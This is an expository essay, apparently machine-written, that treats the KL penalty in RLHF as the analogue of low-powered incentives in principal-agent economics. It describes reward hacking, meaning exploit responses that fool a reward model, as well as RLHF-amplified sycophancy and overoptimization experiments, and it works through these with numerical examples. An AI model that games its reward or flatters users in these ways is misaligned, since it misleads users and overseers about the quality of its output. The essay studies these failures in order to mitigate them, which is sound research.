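# KL-regularized reinforcement learning as the analogue of low-powered incentives

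## Weak incentives at work and reward training in language models

A low-powered incentive is pay that depends weakly, or not at all, on measured performance. Most employees earn a salary, perhaps with a small bonus, even where the employer could count part of what they produce. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a related choice when they train a model to earn a high numerical score. Because the score is an imperfect measure of what they want, many developers restrain the training, most often by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Economists have developed a theory of when weak incentives work better than strong ones, which can be used as one way to judge such restraints.

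### Paying for the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken expression, and to drill the basic skills that standardized exams cover. The paper's model shows that the opponents can be right, and that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when good measures exist and workers respond strongly to money.

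In the model, an agent (the teacher) chooses how much effort t₁, t₂ and so on to put into each task, at a personal cost C(t). A principal (the school) receives the benefit B(t) but sees only noisy signals of some of the efforts. The principal first offers a wage with a fixed part and a bonus, where the slope α is the extra pay per unit of measured performance. The agent then picks the efforts that maximize expected pay minus cost, minus a charge for risk, because noise in the signal makes income uncertain. With one signal, the charge is ½rα²σ², where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. The fixed part of the wage only divides the gains between the two parties, so the principal chooses the slope that maximizes B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ², given how the agent will respond to it.

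With a single task the answer is simple. The agent adds effort until the marginal cost equals the slope, C′(t) = α, and the best slope is

α = B′ / (1 + r·σ²·C″)

Here B′ is the value to the principal of a little more effort, and C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises, so an agent with a large C″ responds little to pay. Without noise, the principal passes on the full value of the work. If B′ = 1 and r·C″ = 1, a noise variance of 1 halves the slope and a variance of 4 cuts it to a fifth. The bonus should be weaker when measurement is noisier, but in this formula noise alone never reduces it to zero.

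A second task changes more than the size of the bonus. Let task 1 be basic skills, which the test measures, and task 2 higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. For a teacher who does some of both, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where subscripts on B and C mark derivatives with respect to the two efforts. The new term in the numerator is a deduction for what the bonus drives out. Each extra unit of test preparation displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of the other kind of teaching, and each of those is worth B₂. Suppose both kinds are worth 1 at the margin and a unit of test preparation displaces 0.6 units of the rest. Then even a perfectly accurate test justifies a slope of only 0.4. If the displaced teaching is worth more than the test preparation, the formula gives a negative slope. The deduction can also change sign: if teaching basic skills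 makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than it otherwise would. Much of the dispute over test-based pay thus turns on whether the two activities compete for a teacher's time or support each other.

A fixed wage can be exactly optimal even when the two tasks compete only in part. If the formula gives a negative slope and the teacher can lower the scores at no personal cost, a negative slope would only reward spoiled tests, and the best bonus can be zero. A fixed wage can also be optimal when the tasks compete completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-remodelling contract in which the builder has one stock of attention to divide, so the builder's cost depends only on total effort. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without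 some of these. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, rewards only attention to the deadline, so the builder puts everything into the deadline and the job is worth nothing. A negative slope makes the builder ignore the deadline and work less overall. Under a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either task, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks. The proof holds even for a builder who does not mind risk, so the result does not depend on the noise term.

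This argument assumes that the builder will do some useful work without a bonus. In section 3 of the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and dislike working beyond it. A worker who disliked the first hour as much as the tenth would do nothing for a flat wage, so the principal would have to pay for measured output or get no work. Economists had usually ignored this assumption because it does not affect the best contract when there is only one task, but with several tasks it determines whether a flat wage is useful.

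The same reasoning explains an observation by the economist Oliver Williamson, who contrasted the "low-powered" incentives of employees with the "high-powered" ones of independent contractors. An employee who uses the firm's equipment can raise output by neglecting its upkeep, and upkeep is hard to value, so the firm keeps the bonus on output small. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive on sales or profit. They also cite studies of the electronics industry by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force rather than hire outside representatives. These patterns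 fit the theory, but other explanations are possible, and Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves offer two for the sales-force data.

An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it. Such restrictions are easier to impose on staff than on an outside agency, for example when an employer wants to forbid selling other firms' products. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and that employers use them most where performance is hard to assess. In their model, as measurement gets noisier, the best bonus shrinks and the list of forbidden activities grows. A salesperson on commission may therefore be allowed to make personal calls during business hours when a bureaucrat on a fixed wage is not, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to selling.

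In his economics Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a second source of distortion, in which effort can inflate the measure itself. Suppose the principal values only e₁, but the measure records e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is padding. If the agent's cost is e₁²/2 + e₂²/2, a slope of α produces α units of real work and α units of padding. The work is worth α and the total cost is α², so the surplus, α − α², is largest at α = ½, even though the measure contains no noise. The lecture also gives real cases of inflated measures. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 competency test in 44 of 56 schools. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to sell more products per customer opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

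Such cases are often called examples of Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Unlike this maxim, the incentive model gives guidance on how strong an incentive should be, because it ties the best strength to quantities such as the noise in the measure and the value of the work that the bonus displaces.

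### From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward goals that people can recognize more easily than define. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model.

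A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this probability distribution a policy, written π. A model that has just been trained on internet text tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and the model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then drifts into executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences. Developers usually start this further training with examples of good answers, and the model just before reward training serves as the reference policy, π₀. Its behavior is already useful and corresponds to the work that the agent does without a bonus in the employment model.

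In the second step, the model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit the reward model, a separate network that gives any response a single score, U. In the usual form, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is 1/(1 + e^−(U(a)−U(b))). A response that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Developers adjust the network until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

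The resulting score is the proxy reward, U. The designers want the true utility, V, and the reward error is X = U − V. In Holmström's padding example, U is e₁ + e₂, V is e₁ and X is e₂. Similarly, if people tend to prefer longer or more flattering answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, whether or not the designers value length or flattery.

In the third step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and the rest less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Lambert notes that because the reward signal is at best a proxy, training is prone to overoptimization, in which the proxy reward still rises while true utility falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured that decline under controlled conditions.

 

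Developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from a fixed check such as a unit test or a known answer.

### The KL penalty

*RLHF Deciphered*, a survey, traces the usual restraint to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who proposed in 2019 to keep a copy of the initial model and penalize the trained model for straying from it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the purpose as stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model and drifting into nonsensical text. The distance in the penalty is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy:

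D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all responses y. It averages the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old probability, weighting each response by its new probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of ½. If training raises A to 0.9 and lowers B to 0.1, the divergence is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Raising A to 1 gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats. Promoting a response that is rare under the reference policy produces a larger divergence. If the reference policy gave A a probability of only 0.01, raising it to ½ would give about 1.61 nats, and if it gave A zero probability, any use of A would make the divergence infinite. The divergence is also asymmetric, and swapping the two policies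 in the first case gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

Training with the penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β·D_KL(π‖π₀)

where E[U] is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of each nat. Suppose A scores one point more than B in the first case. Raising A from ½ to 0.9 then gains 0.4 points of average reward. At β = 0.5 the move costs 0.18 points and is worth making; at β = 2 it costs 0.74 and is not. A larger β therefore means weaker pressure from the reward, and the best policy for a given β has an exact formula. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes.

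A reward model learns from responses that some earlier policy produced, and its scores are most reliable for similar responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy where the reward model stays accurate, and adds that it also limits how much the policy can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is more critical and calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since training still maximizes a faulty score, only over a smaller set of policies. This criticism is correct, but it applies equally to paying teachers a flat salary, which does nothing to improve the test. A flat salary is worth paying because of the work teachers do without a bonus, and the value of a KL penalty likewise depends on the quality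 of the reference policy.

In one respect, the KL penalty resembles a workplace rule more than a small bonus. It penalizes departures from the reference model's behaviour whether or not they would earn reward, much as an employer restricts what staff may do in office hours.

### Who connected the two fields

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared reward functions with contracts. Real contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee every contingency and courts cannot verify every fact. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, and the paper treats a misspecified reward as the normal case. Its advice on measurement is taken directly from Holmström and Milgrom. A designer who tells a robot to fetch coffee has set two tasks, fetching the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room, and only the first is easy to score. Similarly,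 the designer of a self-driving car can easily reward it for a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but not for consideration toward other drivers. The designer may then do better to reward speed less strongly than possible, or to leave some easily measured outcome unrewarded.

That advice concerns the weight on particular rewards. A KL penalty instead weakens the whole learned reward relative to the pull of a reference policy, and the multitask argument in the 2018 paper does not extend to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that an employee has personal wants and needs a reason to serve the employer's, whereas an AI system gets its goal from the designer, so a conflict arises only where the stated reward differs from what the designer values. Risk aversion, which weakens the bonus in the single-task formula, has no obvious counterpart in such a system. This hurts the comparison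 less than it seems, because the fixed-wage result holds even for a risk-neutral employee.

The latest explicit link is a proof by Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers and that the system divides a fixed stock of resources among these dimensions. An optimized system then puts too little into the dimensions that the evaluation misses. In their model the system weighs tasks by a mixture of the evaluation's priorities and the designer's own, and the distortion vanishes as the evaluation's share goes to zero. This is another form of the argument for weak incentives. However, Wang and Huang treat that share as something to estimate from behaviour, and their proof does not involve KL penalties. The argument also depends heavily on the fixed stock of resources. They accept that the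 distortion shrinks when effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one, as better reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence.

Economists have also begun to study training itself as an incentive problem. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a missed case is far worse than a false alarm. They trained one version with a loss that counted pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as the others. They trained a second with an ordinary loss and applied the 99-to-1 weighting to its predictions afterwards. The second version did better even by the weighted standard, at every stage of training and in every run. Autor and colleagues explain that a classifier has two incentivized tasks, learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to report, and that the heavy weighting corrected the choice of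 what to report but weakened the incentive to learn. The experiment used no KL penalty or human comparisons, but it shows that changing training incentives can affect what a model learns as well as how it uses what it has learned.

Some researchers have also proposed applying ideas from machine learning to institutions. A model trained on a proxy for the intended goal often improves on both at first, then keeps improving on the proxy while getting worse at the goal, much as a school can raise test scores while education declines. Standard remedies in machine learning include penalizing extreme solutions, adding noise and stopping training early. Suggested institutional versions include quizzes at random times to discourage cramming and a halt in trading when prices swing too widely. These suggestions draw on regularization in general rather than the KL penalty specifically.

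## How the KL penalty sets the strength of a learned reward

If the model could represent any policy at all, the one that maximizes E[U] − β·D_KL(π‖π₀) would be

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add to one. Each response starts from its old probability and receives a multiplier that grows exponentially with its score. Researchers call this reweighting exponential tilting.

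Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result with algebra alone. Call the tilted policy π*. Taking logarithms of its formula gives U(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. For any other candidate policy q, putting this expression for U into the objective yields

E_q[U] − β·D_KL(q‖π₀) = β·log Z − β·D_KL(q‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is a loss of β for each nat of q's divergence from π*. It is zero only when q equals π*, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. The argument requires the average of exp(U/β) under π₀ to be finite. This holds whenever the set of responses is finite or the score is bounded above, and it fails for heavy-tailed rewards with no upper bound.

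The formula is easier to read as a statement about odds. For two responses a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((U(a) − U(b))/β)

One extra point of score multiplies a response's odds by 1.28 at β = 4, by 2.72 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores. The Bradley–Terry model gives a natural scale, because exp(U(a) − U(b)) is the odds that a person prefers a to b. If raters prefer a by three to one, training at β = 1 triples the odds of a over b. Training at β = 0.5 multiplies them by nine, and at β = 0.1 by about 59,000.

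Real training only approximates this optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approach it when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Researchers can also compute the tilt without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, reweights them exponentially by score, and calculates true utility (from a gold reward model) and KL divergence exactly on that pool. Because the samples start out equally likely, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. The method also does not cover responses too rare to appear in the sample.

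### Origins and the Bayesian reading

The exponential form long predates its use in language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. By Dymetman's account, Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 reached it independently in control theory, Todorov by imposing a KL penalty on a controller. Ziebart derived the version with a uniform reference policy in 2010. Researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered it. The penalty that Jaques and colleagues had proposed became part of RLHF, and Shapira and colleagues take their statement of the objective from Ziegler and colleagues, who trained language models on human preferences in 2019. Dymetman credits Ouyang and colleagues with establishing the standard RLHF setting in 2022.

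Developers who adjust β to hold the divergence near a target are solving the same problem with a limit K on the KL divergence instead of a fixed penalty weight. Dymetman proves that, among all policies with the same average reward, the tilted policy has the smallest divergence from π₀, so no other policy gets more proxy reward within the same limit. Under this limit, β is the penalty weight at which the tilted policy's divergence equals K.

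Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2022 to view the procedure as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, exp(U/β) acts as the likelihood, and the tilted policy is the posterior. β then sets how much weight the reward gets as evidence, and a designer who distrusts the reward model should raise β to reduce that weight. In this view, the penalty also helps define the goal. As β falls to zero, the target shrinks to whichever response scores highest, however strange, which amounts to treating the reward model as infallible.

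In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives β·log(π/π₀) plus a constant, and substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting method, direct preference optimization, trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

### An employee with the same objective

Imagine an employee who, with no bonus, produces responses with the probabilities in π₀. Departing from these habits takes effort, and the effort costs the employee θ·D_KL(π‖π₀), where θ measures how hard change is for this person. The employer pays a salary plus s for each point of U. An employee who does not mind risk maximizes

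s·E[U] − θ·D_KL(π‖π₀)

because the salary is the same whatever the employee does. Dividing by s gives the training objective with β = θ/s. The employee therefore chooses the tilted policy, and halving the bonus has exactly the same effect as doubling β. A flat wage corresponds to an infinite β, under which the employee carries on as before.

In economics, Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000) uses an effort cost of this kind, supposing that a person must exert effort to implement any desired outcome. One form of that cost yields the logit model, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) interprets the KL term as the cost of processing information to make a decision.

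A related literature studies contracts with an agent who can choose any probability distribution over outcomes. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) traces this approach to a 1987 paper by Holmström and Milgrom. It also cites two recent works in which the agent's cost is the KL divergence from an initial distribution, including Mattsson and Weibull's *An analytically solvable principal-agent model* (2023). Krähmer's *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (2025) states the rule that the agent's choice follows in such models, using the case of an entrepreneur who raises money from an investor. For every outcome that can occur, what the entrepreneur keeps must equal the marginal cost of making that outcome more likely, plus a constant. With a KL cost, the marginal cost is θ·log(π/π₀) plus a constant. Setting it equal to s·U gives the exponential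 tilt again.

These models do not recommend weak incentives, however. Mattsson and Weibull find that the best contract for a risk-neutral agent is pure debt, which is a high-powered incentive because the principal takes output up to a fixed sum and the agent keeps everything beyond it. Hebert's *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (2018) models the effort cost as a divergence, with KL as a special case, and concludes that debt minimizes the combined losses from lax effort and excessive risk-taking. The contracts in these papers depend on the project's actual return, so U and V are the same. Any reason to keep the bonus small must therefore come from errors in the reward, and from where those errors lie, rather than from the KL effort cost alone.

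### When more pressure helps

Write λ for the reward strength 1/β. When λ rises a little, the log-probability of each response changes at the rate U(y) − E[U]. Responses that score above the current average gain, and the others lose. Multiplying these changes by V and adding them up gives

dE[V]/dλ = E[V·U] − E[V]·E[U] = Cov(V, U)

where the averages and the covariance refer to the current policy, not the reference policy. The same calculation for the proxy reward gives dE[U]/dλ = Var(U), which is never negative, so proxy reward cannot fall as pressure increases. True utility can.

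At λ = 0 the current policy is π₀. If proxy reward and true utility are positively correlated under π₀, raising λ slightly increases true utility. True utility keeps rising with λ until the covariance between the two under the current policy reaches zero. Since V = U − X, this covariance equals Var(U) − Cov(X, U), and it is zero when an extra point of proxy reward consists, on average, entirely of error. In principle the covariance can cross zero several times, which can give the designer several peaks in true utility to compare.

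Consider a prompt with three possible answers. The reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.30, and it has U = 2 and V = 2. A plain answer has probability 0.699 and scores zero on both. An exploit, which fools the reward model, has probability 0.001, with U = 10 and V = −5. Under π₀ true utility averages 0.30·2 − 0.001·5 = 0.595. At β = 2 the multipliers are e¹ for the good answer, 1 for the plain one and e⁵ for the exploit. The unnormalized weights are 0.815, 0.699 and 0.148, and dividing by their sum, 1.663, gives the new probabilities. The same steps for other values of β produce this table:

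| | Good answer | Plain answer | Exploit | E[U] | E[V] | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.595 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 41.0% | 58.0% | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| β = 3.16 | 43.9% | 54.3% | 1.8% | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| β = 2 | 49.0% | 42.0% | 8.9% | 1.87 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| β = 1 | 8.9% | 2.8% | 88.3% | 9.01 | −4.24 | 5.79 |

The covariance reaches zero near β = 3.16, where true utility peaks. At β = 2 the good answer is more common than at the peak, but the exploit reduces true utility by more than the extra good answers add.

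The correlation between U and V under π₀ is 0.88, so a designer who tested this reward model on ordinary responses would find little wrong with it. But the exploit scores eight points more than the good answer, so each unit of λ multiplies the exploit's odds against the good answer by e⁸, or about 3,000. The odds start at 1 to 300 and are even at β = 1.4. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer in the reference policy would only lower that point to β = 0.63, because the protection that rarity gives against a large reward error grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

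Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the total change in any trait g:

E_π[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, exp(λU)) / Z

This time the covariance is taken under the reference policy, so samples from the untrained model are in principle enough to predict the result. When λ is small, the change is approximately λ·Cov_π₀(g, U). For true utility in the three-answer case, this approximation predicts a gain of 0.20 at β = 4, where the actual gain is 0.17. At β = 1 it predicts a gain of 0.79, but utility falls by 4.83.

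Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees. The change in p is proportional to p·(1 − p), multiplied by the gap between agreeing and correcting responses in their average value of exp(λU). Under weak pressure, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have the higher average score. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can reverse the sign, as the exploit does in the table. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs changes little, because p is close to zero. In computational experiments, they found that reward gaps were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. They propose correcting this error without changing β, by adding a penalty for agreement to the reward. The penalty is chosen to stop sycophancy from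 increasing while otherwise staying as close as possible to the usual optimum.

### Normally distributed scores

The result is very different if U and V are jointly normal under π₀, with standard deviations σ_U and σ_V and correlation ρ. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean and leaves its variances and covariances alone. The covariance is therefore always ρ·σ_U·σ_V, and at reward strength λ true utility has risen by λ·ρ·σ_U·σ_V. The divergence is λ²·σ_U²/2. Setting that equal to the budget K gives λ·σ_U = √(2K), and so

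gain in E[V] = ρ·σ_V·√(2K)

With ρ = 0.6 and σ_V = 1, a budget of 2 nats yields a gain of 1.2, and doubling that gain takes a budget of 8 nats. Each additional nat adds less, but the gain keeps growing as long as ρ is positive. Jointly normal scores with a positive correlation therefore cannot explain the fall in true utility that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured.

The normal case also shows that noise in the reward has different effects under a fixed β and a fixed budget K. Suppose the reward error X is independent of V. At a given λ, the gain is λ·σ_V², however noisy the reward is. But noise raises the divergence to λ²·(σ_V² + σ_X²)/2, because the policy also moves toward responses with favourable errors. With a noisier reward model, a designer who fixes β therefore gets the same improvement with more drift, while one who fixes K gets less improvement.

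### Selection in place of diverted effort

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home-remodelling example, a builder offered a punctuality bonus shifts attention away from everything else. A tilted policy has no attention to shift and only changes the probabilities of responses that the reference policy could already produce.

*Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* describes a procedure that draws a response from the reference policy, accepts or rejects it at random according to its score, and repeats until one is accepted. The right acceptance probability is exp((U − U_max)/β), where U_max is the highest possible score. In the three-answer example at β = 4, this filter accepts every exploit, 14 percent of good answers and 8 percent of plain ones, and needs about ten draws to produce an answer. At β = 1 it needs nearly 900, because it rejects almost everything except the exploit. The page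 advises against a large λ, to avoid overfitting to a reward function that may be wrong.

Two responses with the same score pass the filter equally often, so their relative proportions stay the same as under the reference policy π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) makes the general point that KL-regularized training preserves the base policy while tilting it by the reward. Suppose half of the reference policy's correct proofs are clearly written, and the reward model scores only correctness. Half of the correct proofs will still be clear after training, whatever the value of β. More generally, a quality that is statistically independent of U under the reference policy does not change. An unmeasured quality becomes less common only if it is rarer among high-scoring responses than among low-scoring ones.

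In the builder example, the smallest bonus for punctuality destroys the value of the job, whereas a small λ can only change a policy by a small amount. Competition for limited effort still matters, though. A fixed-length answer that uses more words on flattery has fewer left for substance, so the two are negatively related in the reference policy's responses, and tilting toward flattery tends to reduce substance. The equal-score property also belongs to the exact optimum. Real training adjusts parameters that many responses share, and may favour one of two equally scored answers for reasons unrelated to the reward.

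### Wang and Huang's model of diverted effort

Wang and Huang keep the economists' mechanism, a fixed stock of effort to divide. Each evaluated dimension of quality receives the weight a·r + (1 − a)·w, where r is the evaluation's weight on it and w the designer's. A dimension outside the evaluation receives only (1 − a)·w. The parameter a, between zero and one, expresses how far the evaluation drives behaviour. (Wang and Huang write it λ.)

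Suppose two dimensions matter equally to the designer, quality in each is the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with the correct weight. At a = 0.5, the evaluated dimension takes 80 percent of the effort, and total quality is 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split. At a = 0.1, it takes 55 percent, and total quality is only about 0.002 below the even split.

However, the model can't be used to determine how strong the evaluation should be, because at a = 0 the system already pursues the designer's goals perfectly and the evaluation can only make things worse. KL-regularized training, by contrast, uses a reward because the reference policy falls short. Removing the reward returns the reference policy, which in the three-answer example gives a good answer less than a third of the time.

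If log π₀ represented the designer's own goals, a would equal 1/(1 + β), because the tilted policy satisfies log π = log π₀ + U/β, up to a constant, and so gives log π₀ and U relative weights of β to 1. In the example, log π₀ does not represent those goals, since the reference policy favours plain answers over good ones. Wang and Huang estimate a by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, which measures a different quantity. Switching off the reward model after training leaves the tilted policy in place, so a model that training has pushed very far from π₀ could behave identically in both conditions and appear to have an a of zero.

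Their main practical proposal is to compute a distortion index for each dimension, a·r/w + (1 − a), from the reward model's gradients before deployment. If raters cannot tell correct but uncomfortable answers from pleasant wrong ones, the reward model overweights satisfaction and the index predicts sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' condition often gives the same prediction, but it also depends on how much the reference policy's responses vary. The index does not depend on the reference policy, so it makes the same prediction for a model that agrees with half of its users' false beliefs and for one that agrees with almost none.

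Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when systems use tools. With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs that may interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of T. If evaluation resources grow more slowly than the number of dimensions, the share of dimensions evaluated falls toward zero. This counting argument is sound given its assumptions. They further conclude that distortion must eventually exceed any given level, but this assumes that distortion always increases as coverage falls, which their earlier proposition does not prove. Their reply to designers who score a whole task at once is also weak. They say a single score covers a single dimension, but the system in their own model maximizes a single weighted sum, which can cover every dimension that has a weight in it.

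### Who sets the cost and who bears it

For an employee, θ is a fact about the person. An employer can change the bonus but has to find out how hard it is for the employee to change habits. A developer chooses both β and the reference policy.

The employer must also compensate the employee for effort, or the employee will leave. The employer's best bonus therefore maximizes E[V] − θ·D_KL(π‖π₀), and not E[V] alone. As λ rises, the divergence grows at the rate λ·Var(U). Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives Cov(V, U) = θ·λ·Var(U), and because θ·λ = s,

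s = Cov(V, U) / Var(U)

An employer's best bonus equals the slope of a regression of true utility on measured performance, under the behaviour that the bonus produces. Because the employee's effort is a real cost, the employer stops raising the bonus while the covariance between true utility and measured performance is still positive. Nobody bears the KL penalty as a cost in this way, so a developer who cares only about true utility can keep strengthening the learned reward until its covariance with true utility is zero.

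Holmström's padding example is a special case. Suppose V and X are independent normal variables with a variance of 1 and a mean of zero under π₀. Shifting their means to e₁ and e₂ produces a divergence of e₁²/2 + e₂²/2, which is the effort cost in his lecture, and the formula gives his answer, a bonus of one half. The employer keeps the bonus low because half of the effort it pays for is padding. A developer in the same situation has no such reason to limit λ, since true utility equals λ and keeps rising with it. Padding that only wastes effort therefore doesn't justify a large β. A large β is justified only when the reward has errors like the exploit's, which drive the covariance below zero.

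Weak pressure from the reward can also leave the user worse off. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With these values as rewards and β = 1, the trained model gives the neutral answer only 23 percent of the time. If the designer reports rewards of 0 and 3 instead, that rises to 69 percent, and the user's average utility rises from 1.23 to 1.69. With only two answers, tripling the gap between the rewards has the same effect as lowering β to one third.

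With more answers, a designer can reshape the reward in ways that no change in β can match. Wang and colleagues assume that the designer chooses the reward first, the model responds to it, and rewards must lie between 0 and B. The best reward is then B for every response whose utility is above the resulting policy's average utility, and 0 for every response below that average. They approximated this reward by sampling from the base model without retraining it, and GPT-4 judged the results at least as good as each baseline's in more than 66 percent of comparisons on average. Their proof assumes that the learned reward is the user's true utility, but they also report that bounding the reward reduces reward hacking.

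The three-answer example shows why a bound can help even when the reward is wrong. If the designer caps every score at 2, the exploit scores no more than the good answer, and the two keep their original ratio of 1 to 300 whatever the value of β. At β = 1, the cap raises true utility from −4.24 to 1.50. Without the cap, true utility is at most 0.79 for any β. But to set the cap, the designer has to know roughly where high scores stop being believable.

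## Experiments that optimize a reward model past its useful range

A developer who caps the reward or chooses β needs to know roughly where high scores stop being reliable. Researchers can find that point by optimizing well past it and comparing the proxy reward with scores from a judge they trust more.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used people as the trusted judge. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and a KL penalty. With moderate optimization, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger without reward training. The researchers then trained policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different β. Summaries improved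 under light optimization but got worse under heavier optimization, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

One of these policies ended 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a job search followed the same template, down to the misspelling "thoght".

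### A gold model in place of people

Mapping the decline in detail would take more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they recorded the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10 percent of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually one of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and the variance was one.

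Here the gold score is the true utility V, and researchers can compute it for any response. But the experiment covers only the errors a proxy makes in imitating the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the errors of real labelers, who may choose a response that merely looks right.

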